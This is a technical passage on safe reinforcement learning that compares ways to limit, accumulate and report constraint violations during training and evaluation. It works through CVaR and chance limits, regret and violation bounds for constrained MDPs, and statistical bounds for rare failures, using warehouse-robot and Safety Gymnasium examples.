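| Task | Cost: PPO | Cost: CVaR limit | Reward: PPO | Reward: CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
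| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained robot earned 89% less reward than an unconstrained policy on Button, 35% less on Circle and 38% less on Goal, but more on Push. This comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from CVaR and how much from avoiding danger at all. Ten episodes are also too few to find rare failures reliably, since the erratic policy would get through all ten without a violation 60% of the time.

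Limiting the CVaR of episode totals instead again requires giving the agent the remaining budget. For a fixed $\nu$, an episode's excess over $\nu$ is the cost it incurs after a budget of $\nu$ has run out. The designer can record only this excess and limit its expected total, then search for the best $\nu$. The signal is sparse because only episodes whose total cost exceeds $\nu$ contribute to it, roughly one in 20 at $\beta = 0.05$.

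### Certifying a chance limit

For a chance limit on the total, the remaining budget makes it possible to calculate the chance of overspending one step at a time. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build a table of $q(s,b,t)$, the probability that an agent in state $s$ at time $t$ with budget $b$ will overspend. If $a$ is the action the policy takes and $b'$ is the budget left after it,

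$$q(s,b,t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; q(s',b',t+1).$$

At the end of the episode, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the warehouse robot has 9 units left and will cross the danger zone twice more. If the first crossing costs 2, it has 7 left and a 50% chance of overspending on the second. If the first costs 8, it has 1 left and is certain to overspend. Its overall chance of overspending is therefore 75%.

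Lu and Yi keep the table finite by rounding the budget down and each cost up, which can only overstate the risk. They estimate the unknown transition probabilities from samples and use the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. They can check every candidate policy with the same samples instead of collecting new ones for each.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is

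$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward and $\rho$ is a safety margin in the violation probability. The first term is the same as for learning without a safety limit. The second is the price of certifying the chance limit. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of one percentage point, it comes to a million samples per pair, and halving the margin quadruples it. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

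They tested the method on a model of a small power grid with a battery. The battery's controller had to allow at most a 15% chance that the discounted total of line overloads would exceed 0.3. For comparison, they also tried limiting the expected total to $0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.045$, which guarantees the same 15% limit by Markov's inequality. They ran 60 trials at each sample size.

With 5,000 samples per pair, the chance-limit method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.46376. The expected-cost method needed more data and found no policy it could certify with up to 10,000 samples. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its best return was 4.45525, but this was only 0.2% lower. The loss could be larger in problems where safety and reward conflict more.

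The guarantee assumes a small, finite problem in which each action has only a few possible outcomes, and a planner that can find the best policy under the chance limit. That policy may be hard to compute even with enough samples. A second algorithm, for policies that choose actions at random, doesn't need that planner. It improves the policy gradually and then checks it on new episodes. With one constraint, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the check alone takes about 74,000 episodes, and the algorithm may still end with no policy that passes.

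## Adding up violations during training

The policy changes slightly from episode to episode during training. Early policies can exceed a cost limit that the final policy meets, so a designer may have to add up violations over all of training as well as costs within each episode.

These violations harm nobody when a policy is trained in simulation or from recorded runs. Mestres and colleagues, for example, trained their humanoid in simulation and put only finished policies on the physical robot. But a robot that learns on the warehouse floor hits real shelves, and a program that learns drug doses by trying them exposes patients to its early mistakes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists driving, robotics, finance and healthcare among the fields where safety rules matter, and warns that even one violation can cause substantial problems.

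### Signed and positive violation

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that runs episode $k$ of $K$. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, compare two ways to add up its excess over the limit $d$:

$$V_{\text{signed}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

In the *signed* sum, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, while the *positive* sum counts only the amounts above the limit. Some researchers call these soft and hard violation, respectively. The table applies both sums to four invented training histories of 100 episodes, with a limit of 25.

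| Cost of each episode's policy | Signed sum | Positive sum | Longest stretch over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 and 0 in turn | 0 | 1,250 | 1 |
| 50 in the first half, 0 in the second | 0 | 1,250 | 50 |
| 650 in two separate episodes, 0 in the rest | −1,200 | 1,250 | 1 |

The signed sum is the right measure if harm adds up across training, as repair bills for scratched shelves do. But if each episode exposes a different worker to a poison, a later safe episode doesn't help the worker who received a double dose. The positive sum suits that case better, although it is the same for 50 moderate overdoses as for two enormous ones when the total excess is the same.

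Both sums use each policy's expected cost, not the actual cost of each episode, so a policy with an expected cost of 25 adds nothing to either sum, even if its cost varies widely between episodes.

### Why a multiplier makes the cost alternate

A Lagrange multiplier can produce the second history. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses one of two routes in each episode. The bold route has a cost of 50 and earns 20 more reward than the cautious route, which has no cost. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the bold route's advantage is $20 - 50\lambda$, so the robot prefers it whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.4.

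If the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0.30 and the step size is 0.01, the robot takes the bold route, exceeds the limit by 25, and the multiplier rises to 0.55. The cautious route is then better, and its cost is 25 under the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.30 and the cycle repeats. A step size of 0.001 doesn't stop the cycle. The multiplier then moves between, for example, 0.390 and 0.415, but the robot still changes route after every update because its best choice switches abruptly at 0.4.

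A neural-network policy changes more gradually, so its cost rises and falls in waves. The multiplier grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and the high penalty then pushes the cost well below it. The multiplier shrinks until the cost rises back to the limit, so it is at its lowest just as the cost starts to exceed the limit again. *CSPO* calls this delay the dual-lag effect. Stooke and colleagues reduce it by making the penalty depend on the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, as well as on the accumulated excess.

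*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) tested in simulation how much this matters. With standard Lagrangian algorithms, the positive sums could grow in proportion to the number of episodes, which means the violations never died out. *Regularised* versions, which add terms to the Lagrangian to smooth the problem, avoided this.

A common form of regularisation gives the policy a bonus for randomness. In the example, a bonus of suitable size makes the robot take the bold route with probability

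$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20 - 50\lambda)/5}},$$

which changes smoothly as $\lambda$ passes 0.4. From the same start and with the step size of 0.01, the expected costs are 36.6, 23.1, 25.5 and 24.9, and they soon settle at 25. The positive sum comes to about 12 instead of 1,250.

### Averaging the policies

The alternating robot meets the limit on average, and a single policy has exactly that average cost. A policy's expected cost is a weighted sum of its occupancies, and Efroni and colleagues note that the average of two policies' occupancies is always the occupancy of some third policy. Averaging the occupancies of the bold and cautious routes therefore gives a policy with an expected cost of $(50+0)/2 = 25$.

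The designer can produce this policy by choosing one of the earlier policies at random before each episode. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state does not give the same result. Suppose one policy enters a side room and acts safely there, while another never enters but would act dangerously if it did. Neither incurs a cost. A policy that averages their action probabilities enters half the time and then acts dangerously half the time, so a quarter of its episodes are unsafe.

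Even when the average cost is correct, no single policy used during training has that cost. Each policy is either bold or cautious, and half of the episodes have a cost of 50. Someone who stops training after a bold episode and keeps the latest policy gets double the permitted cost.

### Guarantees on the two sums

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and costs between 0 and 1. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the costs. Their algorithm OptCMDP keeps a range of plausible values for everything it has to estimate. Before each episode, it looks for the highest-reward policy that could still meet the limit if the unknown values were as favourable as the data allow.

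This optimism keeps the best policy available from the beginning. It also makes dangerous policies look safer than they are, so the agent tries some of them. Each violation is limited by how uncertain the agent is about the places it visits, and every visit reduces that uncertainty. Yu and colleagues give the resulting bound as

$$H^2\sqrt{S^2 A K}$$

for both the regret and the positive sum, ignoring constants and logarithms. A hundred times as many episodes therefore allows ten times the total violation, but only a tenth as much per episode. A bound on the positive sum also limits the number of bad episodes. If the sum is at most 1,250, no more than 125 episodes can exceed the limit by 10 or more. A bound on the signed sum implies nothing of the kind.

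OptCMDP assumes only that some policy meets the limit, but each update requires solving a linear program with about $S^2AH$ variables. With 100 positions, four actions and 1,000 steps, that is 40 million variables. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, reduces this to about 400,000. Two Lagrangian algorithms avoid linear programs with constraints. They assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, though the agent need not know which one. Their signed sums also grow as $\sqrt{K}$, but Efroni and colleagues could not bound their positive sums, and thought this was because of the method rather than a weakness in the proof.

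These rates describe how violations grow, not how many to expect from a real robot. In the same example, the OptCMDP bound is about $2\times10^8\sqrt{K}$, while no policy can have a cost above 1,000 per episode, or $1{,}000K$ in total. The bound falls below this maximum only after about 40 billion episodes.

### Algorithms that never exceed the limit

To avoid violations from the first episode, the agent needs to know at least one safe policy. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), an agent that knows a strictly safe policy and its cost can aim for zero violation with high probability, while one that knows only that such a policy exists and its cost has to accept bounded violation.

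To achieve zero violation, the algorithm still uses optimistic estimates of reward but switches to pessimistic estimates of cost. It adds one margin to its cost estimate for noise in the observed costs and another for errors in its model of the environment. It then considers only policies whose estimated cost, including the margins, is within the limit. At first the margins may be so wide that no policy qualifies, so the agent starts by running the known safe policy and collects data until some do.

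The cost of this caution depends on how far the safe policy is below the limit. Suppose the safe policy costs 10, the best permitted policy costs 25, and each estimate needs a margin of 5. A mixture that uses the best policy in a share $x$ of episodes passes if

$$10 + 15x + 5 \le 25,$$

so $x$ can be at most two-thirds, and the agent gives up a third of the possible improvement. With a margin of 1, it gives up only a fifteenth. But if the safe policy costs 20, the same margin of 1 takes away a fifth. The loss is the margin divided by the gap between the limit and the safe policy's cost. This gap, written $g$ in the next table, therefore appears in the regret bounds.

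| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Bound on positive sum | Needs a known safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | No |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/g$ | 0 | Yes |
| DOPE (2022) | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}/g$ | 0 | Yes |
| DOPE+ (2024) | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/g$ | 0 | Yes |

DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, improves on DOPE by using a tighter margin for errors in the model. It tracks how much future costs vary instead of assuming the worst case at every step. For episodes of 1,000 steps, its regret bound is about twice that of OptCMDP when the gap is 15 and about 32 times as large when the gap is 1. When the gap is a fixed share of $H$, the DOPE+ bound is lower than OptCMDP's for long episodes, but this comes from the sharper analysis and doesn't mean that zero violation improves learning.

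All the algorithms in the table work with an explicit list of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends zero violation to problems with too many states to list, assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $m$ known features. Its algorithm scores each action by an optimistic estimate of reward plus a weight times a pessimistic estimate of safety. It searches for the smallest weight that produces an acceptable policy, and runs the safe policy if even the largest weight fails. The search uses only the agent's estimates, so testing an unsafe candidate causes no violations.

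The new algorithm's regret bound is $\sqrt{m^5H^8K}/g$. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem, which allows violations, has a bound of $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$, so the stricter requirement multiplies the bound by $mH^2/g$. With $m = 10$ features, $H = 100$ steps and a gap of $g = 10$, that is a factor of 10,000. But the earlier algorithm's computation grows as $K^H$, which is $10^{400}$ for $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, so nobody could run it. The new algorithm's computation doesn't depend on the number of states.

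Kitamura and colleagues also show that the number of times the agent falls back on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of $K$. For the same example, the bound is still above a billion. Every safe algorithm they compare has $1/g$ in its regret bound, and it is an open question whether a better method could remove it.

They prefer to limit the total cost of each episode rather than the cost of each step, because a drone can tolerate a brief surge in energy use but not an empty battery. The example doesn't quite fit, because their constraint limits each policy's expected total, not the energy used on each flight.

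### The cost rate over training

These proofs don't cover neural networks, and the guarantees that CPO and RSGF-RL offer during training become approximate in practice. Researchers who train neural networks therefore measure violations as they occur. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues report a *cost rate* over training, which is the total cost since the first episode divided by the total number of steps. If every episode has $H$ steps, and apart from chance,

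$$\text{cost rate} = \frac{d}{H} + \frac{V_{\text{signed}}}{KH}.$$

The cost rate is thus the signed sum in different units. The alternating robot has a rate of 0.025, the same as a robot that is always at the limit.

The cost rate is useful because it includes the early episodes. If a policy incurs a cost of 100 in each of the first 1,000 episodes and 25 in each of the next 9,000, the rate is 0.0325, above the permitted 0.025. But the rate depends on when training stops. Another 10,000 episodes at the limit of 25 would lower it to 0.0288, although the early harm would be the same.

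### Frequency, recovery and lost reward

*CSPO* proposes three measures of the violations themselves. They divide training into *epochs* of 20,000 steps and count an epoch as a violation if its average episode cost is over the limit.

- *Violation frequency* is the share of epochs over the limit, counted after the first 30% of training.
- *Time to safety* is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
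- *Reward preservation* is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it.

The algorithm, also called CSPO, is designed to shorten violations. When the cost exceeds the limit, it immediately adds a second penalty to the one from the multiplier, so the total penalty rises before the multiplier has had time to grow. The second penalty is proportional to the excess, and smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost, which helps avoid overshooting. It disappears once the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem.

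The experiments used nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, and five runs of 10 million steps per method. The table shows the average time to safety, followed by the number of violations. PPO-Lagrangian uses the plain multiplier update, PPO-PID uses the method of Stooke and colleagues, and APPO adds a quadratic penalty without adjusting it to the effect on cost.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | APPO |
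|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.1, 66 | 7.1, 112 | 6.5, 144 | 4.1, 116 |
| Point Button | 3.7, 104 | 5.1, 83 | 5.0, 125 | 5.2, 145 |
| Car Goal | 4.2, 117 | 7.2, 141 | 6.1, 148 | 4.4, 135 |
| Car Button | 4.5, 116 | 11.8, 214 | 12.3, 108 | 5.0, 142 |
| Ant | 5.2, 123 | 14.0, 122 | 8.9, 135 | 4.6, 139 |
| Humanoid | 4.9, 101 | 9.7, 140 | 6.5, 124 | 4.2, 135 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2, 40 | 26.3, 110 | 9.3, 118 | 3.2, 84 |
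| Hopper | 2.3, 13 | 20.7, 83 | 9.5, 114 | 3.0, 129 |
| Swimmer | 4.4, 20 | 8.7, 28 | 12.8, 116 | 5.2, 25 |

The number of violations must be a count of epochs in violation, because 214 separate violations of 11.8 epochs each would not fit into the 500 epochs of training. CSPO recovered faster than the plain multiplier on every task and had the fewest violations of these four methods on six tasks. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five locomotion tasks, so adjusting the penalty did not always speed up recovery. CSPO also responds only after a violation has begun. With episodes of 1,000 steps, an epoch contains 20 episodes, so even with CSPO's recovery time of 3.1 epochs on Point Goal, policies that appear to be over the limit run for about 60 episodes.

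Violation frequency ignores the size of each excess, which makes it sensitive to chance when a policy is close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy's episode costs have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 20. The average cost of 20 episodes then exceeds the limit about 41% of the time, although the policy meets it in expectation. Some of the violations in the table may be due to chance in this way.

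Chance violations also make the average time to safety look better. A method with one violation that lasts 40 epochs has an average of 40. Adding 39 violations of one epoch each lowers the average to about 2, even though nearly twice as many epochs are over the limit. A designer should therefore read the two measures together, and preferably look at the longest violation as well.

CSPO's average reward preservation ranged from 0.91 to 1.01, so recovery usually reduced reward only slightly. The ratio is unreliable when rewards are close to zero, as on Car Button. It is also misleading when rewards are negative, because a fall from −1 to −2 gives a ratio of 2.

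Leaving out the first 30% of training excludes 150 epochs, or about 3,000 episodes, from the violation frequency in these experiments. This makes sense for studying how well a method stays within the limit once it has learned the task, but violations are likely to be worst in the excluded epochs, because the multiplier starts at only 0.001 and the policy has not yet learned to avoid the danger zones. Suppose one method has an average cost of 60 for the first 100 epochs while another stays within the limit, and they behave identically afterwards. Their violation frequencies are equal, but the first method's positive sum is higher by $100 \times 20 \times 35 = 70{,}000$. That difference may not matter in simulation, but a robot learning on the warehouse floor would have caused all of that harm before the count began.

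## Measuring and comparing trained policies

When a designer tests trained policies to choose one, which policy looks safest can depend on how the test adds up costs. Suppose a fast robot delivers a parcel in 200 steps, 10 of them unsafe, while a cautious robot takes 600 steps, 15 of them unsafe. The fast robot has the lower total cost, but the cautious one has the lower cost rate, with 2.5% of its delivery steps unsafe compared with 5%. The table shows how many unsafe steps each robot takes under three tests.

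| Test | Fast robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery | 10 | 15 |
| A shift of 6,000 steps | 300 | 150 |
| 30 deliveries | 300 | 450 |

Over a fixed time, the cautious robot causes less harm but delivers a third as many parcels. For a fixed number of parcels, the fast robot causes less harm. A designer who needs to move 30 parcels but compares only the rate of unsafe steps would pick the cautious robot, which takes 50% more unsafe steps to deliver them.

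### A reversal in published results

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of reversal. Its algorithm, SCPO, limits the expected cost of the worst step in an episode. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to reach a goal without walking through danger zones. SCPO had the lowest cost rate of the methods tested, but a higher cost per episode than several of them. Zhao and colleagues explain that SCPO takes more cautious paths around the zones. Episodes end at the goal, so longer paths mean longer episodes, and small costs add up over more steps. For a humanoid that only has to make the trip once, cost per episode is the relevant measure, and by that measure SCPO was not the safest method.

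Longer paths may not fully explain the reversal, because the two measures cover different periods. The cost per episode comes from the end of training, while the cost rate averages over every step since training began. The humanoid results appear only as curves, but the tables for simpler robots contain similar reversals. In the next table, TRPO-SL is TRPO with an added safety layer that corrects unsafe actions.

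| Task | Method | Cost per episode, end of training | Cost rate, all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, one danger zone | SCPO | 0.0423 | 0.0002 |
| Drone, one danger zone | TRPO-SL | 0.0044 | 0.0004 |
| Drone, four danger zones | SCPO | 0.0545 | 0.0008 |
| Drone, four danger zones | TRPO-SL | 0.0529 | 0.0011 |
| Point robot, eight pillars | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.6632 | 0.0129 |
| Point robot, eight pillars | TRPO-SL | 1.5260 | 0.0074 |

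With one danger zone, SCPO's final cost was almost ten times TRPO-SL's, but its cost rate over training was half TRPO-SL's. TRPO-SL spends the first third of training without a constraint, to collect data for its safety layer. Unconstrained TRPO had a cost rate of 0.0014 on this task. If TRPO-SL had the same rate during its unconstrained third, that alone would add about 0.0005 to its overall rate, enough to account for all of it. The higher rate therefore probably reflects how TRPO-SL trained rather than how its final policy behaves. A designer choosing a finished policy should calculate both measures from the same test episodes. These results average only two training runs per method, so small differences may be due to chance.

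### Correcting for episode length

Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls, which makes an unstable robot look safe. Suppose one robot takes 2 unsafe steps and falls at step 50, while another walks for 1,000 steps and takes 20 unsafe ones. The robot that fell has a tenth of the other's total cost but twice its cost per step. To correct for this, the designer can restart the fallen robot and keep counting until it has also taken 1,000 steps. If every attempt goes like the first, it will take 40 unsafe steps and fall 20 times. The designer should report the falls separately, because the cost may not include them.

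Averaging the rates of individual episodes can also mislead when the episodes differ in length. If a robot has 10 unsafe steps in an episode of 100 steps and none in an episode of 900, the average of the two rates is 5%, but only 1% of its steps were unsafe. The designer can get the share of operating time that was unsafe by dividing the total cost of all episodes by the total number of steps. This calculation also works when episodes end at their first violation.

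When episodes end at a goal, a useful measure is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of goals reached. If the fast robot has a cost of 10 on each of ten attempts but completes only eight deliveries, its cost per delivery is 12.5. Leaving out the two failed attempts would omit a fifth of the total cost.

In some tasks the episode continues after the robot reaches the goal. If both delivery robots then park safely until step 1,000, the fast robot's cost rate is 1% and the cautious robot's is 1.5%, even though the fast robot had the higher rate while driving. The designer should count parked steps only if the robot will also spend that time waiting in deployment.

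When every episode has the same length, the total and the rate always rank policies the same way, but the length still matters. Suppose a robot has a cost of 20 in its first 100 steps, as it leaves a crowded charging station, and then a cost of 1 every 200 steps. Its total is 24.5 after 1,000 steps and 69.5 after 10,000. Multiplying the 1,000-step total by ten would predict 245, which is far too high. The prediction would be too low if danger increased over time instead, for example because a motor gradually overheated. The designer therefore needs at least some test runs as long as a deployment.

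### Safety Gymnasium and the limit of 25

Many recent papers use Safety Gymnasium, which extends the Safety Gym environments. *SB-TRPO* describes two groups of tasks. In the navigation tasks, the robot has to avoid hazards while it reaches goals, pushes objects or drives in circles. In the velocity tasks, a running or swimming robot has to stay under a speed limit. The usual cost limit is still 25 per episode, so the permitted share of unsafe steps doubles if episodes last 500 steps instead of 1,000.

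The limit of 25 is not based on any measurement of harm. *SB-TRPO* argues that a positive limit mixes the safety requirement with an algorithm setting, and illustrates this by raising the limit for other methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the methods became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly and safety clearly worsened. This is a good argument against a positive limit when any violation is catastrophic, but it doesn't rule one out for harms that people can tolerate in small amounts.

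A statement that a method "satisfies the constraint" means little without the limit, because papers use different limits. The customary limit is 25, but Li and colleagues set limits of 5 for the velocity tasks and 20, 35 and 40 for the navigation tasks Goal, Push and Button, respectively. Their method's average cost of 37.5 on Button meets their limit of 40 but would fail a limit of 25. On the humanoid velocity task, a competing method's cost of 5.9 exceeds their limit of 5 but is well below 25.

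Cost units can differ too. In Zhao and colleagues' modified version of Safety Gym, the cost of a danger zone is the robot's depth inside it, while touching a pillar costs 1 per step. Their cost rate for danger zones is therefore an average depth rather than a share of unsafe steps. An episode cost of 0.14 in that environment could come from many shallow entries or a few deep ones, and it is not comparable with a limit of 25 unsafe steps.

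### What recent papers report

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 show what readers can usually learn about when violations happen. Five appeared in earlier sections, and the other two are new here. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains robots to stay safe when an attacker distorts their observations in ways that build up from step to step. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that steers the policy's cost towards the limit from either side.

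| Paper | Cost used in training | Cost reported | Limit | Horizon of the reported cost | Can timing or persistence be recovered from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SB-TRPO* | Discounted total | Mean per episode, share of episodes without a violation | 0 | One episode | No |
| Li and colleagues | Discounted total of learned costs | Mean true cost per episode | 5 to 40 | One episode | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Worst-case discounted total under attack | Mean and standard deviation per episode | Preset | One episode | No |
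| Fan and colleagues | Discounted total | Mean per episode, distance from the limit | Preset | One episode | No |
| *CSPO* | Discounted total | Mean per episode, frequency and length of violations during training | 25 | One episode; 20,000-step epochs for violations | Only across training |
| Lim and Yoo | Episode total estimated from segments | Mean per episode | 25 | 1,000 steps | No |
| Milosevic and colleagues | Survival to a random time | Mean per episode | 25, for comparison | One episode | No |

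None of these reported costs would distinguish the scattered episode from the late run. The time to safety in *CSPO* measures persistence across training, not within an episode. Most of the papers also train with a discounted cost but report the cost of whole episodes, the mismatch described earlier.

*SB-TRPO* also reports the share of episodes without a violation, which can rank methods differently than mean cost does. On the Swimmer Velocity task, SB-TRPO had a mean cost of 0.87, and 98% of its episodes had no violations. CUP, another constrained method, had a lower mean cost of 0.14, but only 90% of its episodes had no violations. Dividing each mean cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives a cost of roughly 44 per unsafe episode for SB-TRPO and 1.4 for CUP. A designer who wants to avoid any violation would prefer SB-TRPO, while one whose costs add up, as repair bills do, would prefer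 CUP. These figures are noisy because SB-TRPO had very few unsafe episodes.

Percentages can mislead when costs are close to zero. Xu and colleagues say their method reduced cost by up to 19,078%, although a non-negative cost can't fall by more than 100%. The cost fell from 34.52 to 0.18, and they divided the difference by the final cost. Dividing by the original cost gives a reduction of 99.5%. If the final cost had been 0.36, the reduction would still be 99%, but the published percentage would have roughly halved.

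### A test procedure

A designer can avoid most of these problems by planning the test before looking at any results. The first decision is the deployment horizon, measured in steps or completed tasks. Setting it early prevents anyone from choosing a horizon that favours a particular policy.

The test conditions should also match deployment. In one task, Xu and colleagues compared their method with a rival trained against an attacker that tries to raise the cost. Under that attacker, the rival's cost was 8.6 and their method's was 15.6. Under an attacker that coordinates its distortions over time, the rival's cost was 25.3 and their method's was 3.8. Neither method is safer under both attackers, so the designer has to decide which attacker is more realistic.

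During the test, the designer should store the cost of every step, with a separate entry for each kind of harm. It also helps to record whether each episode ended at a goal, after a fall or at the time limit. A test of 300 episodes with 1,000 steps each produces 300,000 numbers per cost, which take up less than 3 megabytes. With these records, the designer can calculate any of the measures without running the robot again.

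Four numbers per episode are enough to tell the sample episodes apart.

| Episode | Total | Largest cost | Longest run | First unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 25 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| Early run | 25 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Late run | 25 | 1 | 25 | 975 |
| Single severe step | 25 | 25 | 1 | 500 |

The next step is to report how much each measure varies between episodes of one policy and between training runs. Each training run starts from a different random *seed* and produces a different policy. *SB-TRPO* reports that TRPO-Lagrangian completed 60% of episodes without a violation on the Hopper Velocity task, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points over five runs. Three runs with only safe episodes and two with only unsafe ones would give these figures, and the 60% average would then describe none of the five policies. A designer should test the specific policy to be deployed,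 whereas a researcher who compares algorithms needs the spread over many runs.

A single standard deviation pooled over episodes and seeds hides how much of the variation comes from each. The rival's cost of 8.6 in the attack test had a pooled standard deviation of 39.5. This could happen if 4.5% of episodes had a cost of 190 and the rest had none. With ten policies, those episodes could be spread evenly, or they could all come from one policy that was unsafe in 45% of its episodes. In the second case, the designer could discard that policy.

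The designer should compare rewards last, and only among policies that meet the same cost limit, because breaking the limit often earns more reward. If a rival method exceeds the limit, the designer can retrain it with a stricter one. Li and colleagues did this on the Goal task, lowering a rival's training limit from 20 to as little as 10. The rival's true cost fell, but they report that it still had a worse balance of reward and cost than their own method.

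The designer also needs a rule for borderline cases. In the Goal results described earlier, Li and colleagues' method met the limit of 20 on average, while policies trained on the true costs slightly exceeded it. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the 95% upper bounds on the two means are about 20.4 and 22.5. A designer who requires the upper bound to be under the limit would reject both methods, including the one whose mean meets the limit.

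If a policy's cost is far below the limit, the robot may be too cautious. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward breaks the limit, then the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. If its cost were lower, mixing in a small share of an unconstrained policy would earn more reward and still meet the limit. They therefore report how far the measured cost is from the limit. In their one benchmark task, their method had the cost closest to the limit and earned the most reward, while two other methods had costs well below the limit.

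This distance needs a sign, because costs of 20 and 30 are equally far from a limit of 25. The proof applies only to limits on expected total cost. Under a limit on every single episode, a robot facing uncertain costs usually has to leave some of its budget unused, so a gap below the limit doesn't show that the robot was too cautious.

### Rare violations

A test without any violations doesn't prove that a policy never commits one. If each episode has an independent probability $p$ of containing a violation, the chance that $n$ episodes contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

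$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 episodes without a violation, the designer can claim only that fewer than 1% of episodes contain one. To claim fewer than one in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 such episodes. For ten episodes, as in the CVaR tests by Lee and colleagues, the exact bound is 26%.

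A single violation in 300 episodes raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the designer would need about 470 episodes in total, with no further violations, to bring it back to 1%. Dropping the bad episode as a fluke, or restarting the test until a run has no violations, would make the bound meaningless.

Testing many policies and keeping one that passes creates a similar problem. A policy that has violations in 1% of its episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. If a designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The chosen policy therefore needs to be tested again on new episodes.

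The bound also applies only to episodes like those in the test. If a shift is ten times as long as a test episode and the risk stays constant, a 1% risk per episode becomes 9.6% per shift. Three hundred runs in one warehouse layout are weak evidence of safety in another, because the other layout could have a dangerous corner that none of the runs tested.

When evaluating an algorithm rather than a single policy, the number of training runs also matters. Without attacks, the method of Xu and colleagues had an average cost of zero on all four tasks, over 50 episodes and ten seeds. If that means 50 episodes for each of ten trained policies, the 500 episodes on each task give an upper bound of 0.6% on the violation rate of those ten policies. But with only ten training runs, up to 26% of future runs could still produce an unsafe policy.
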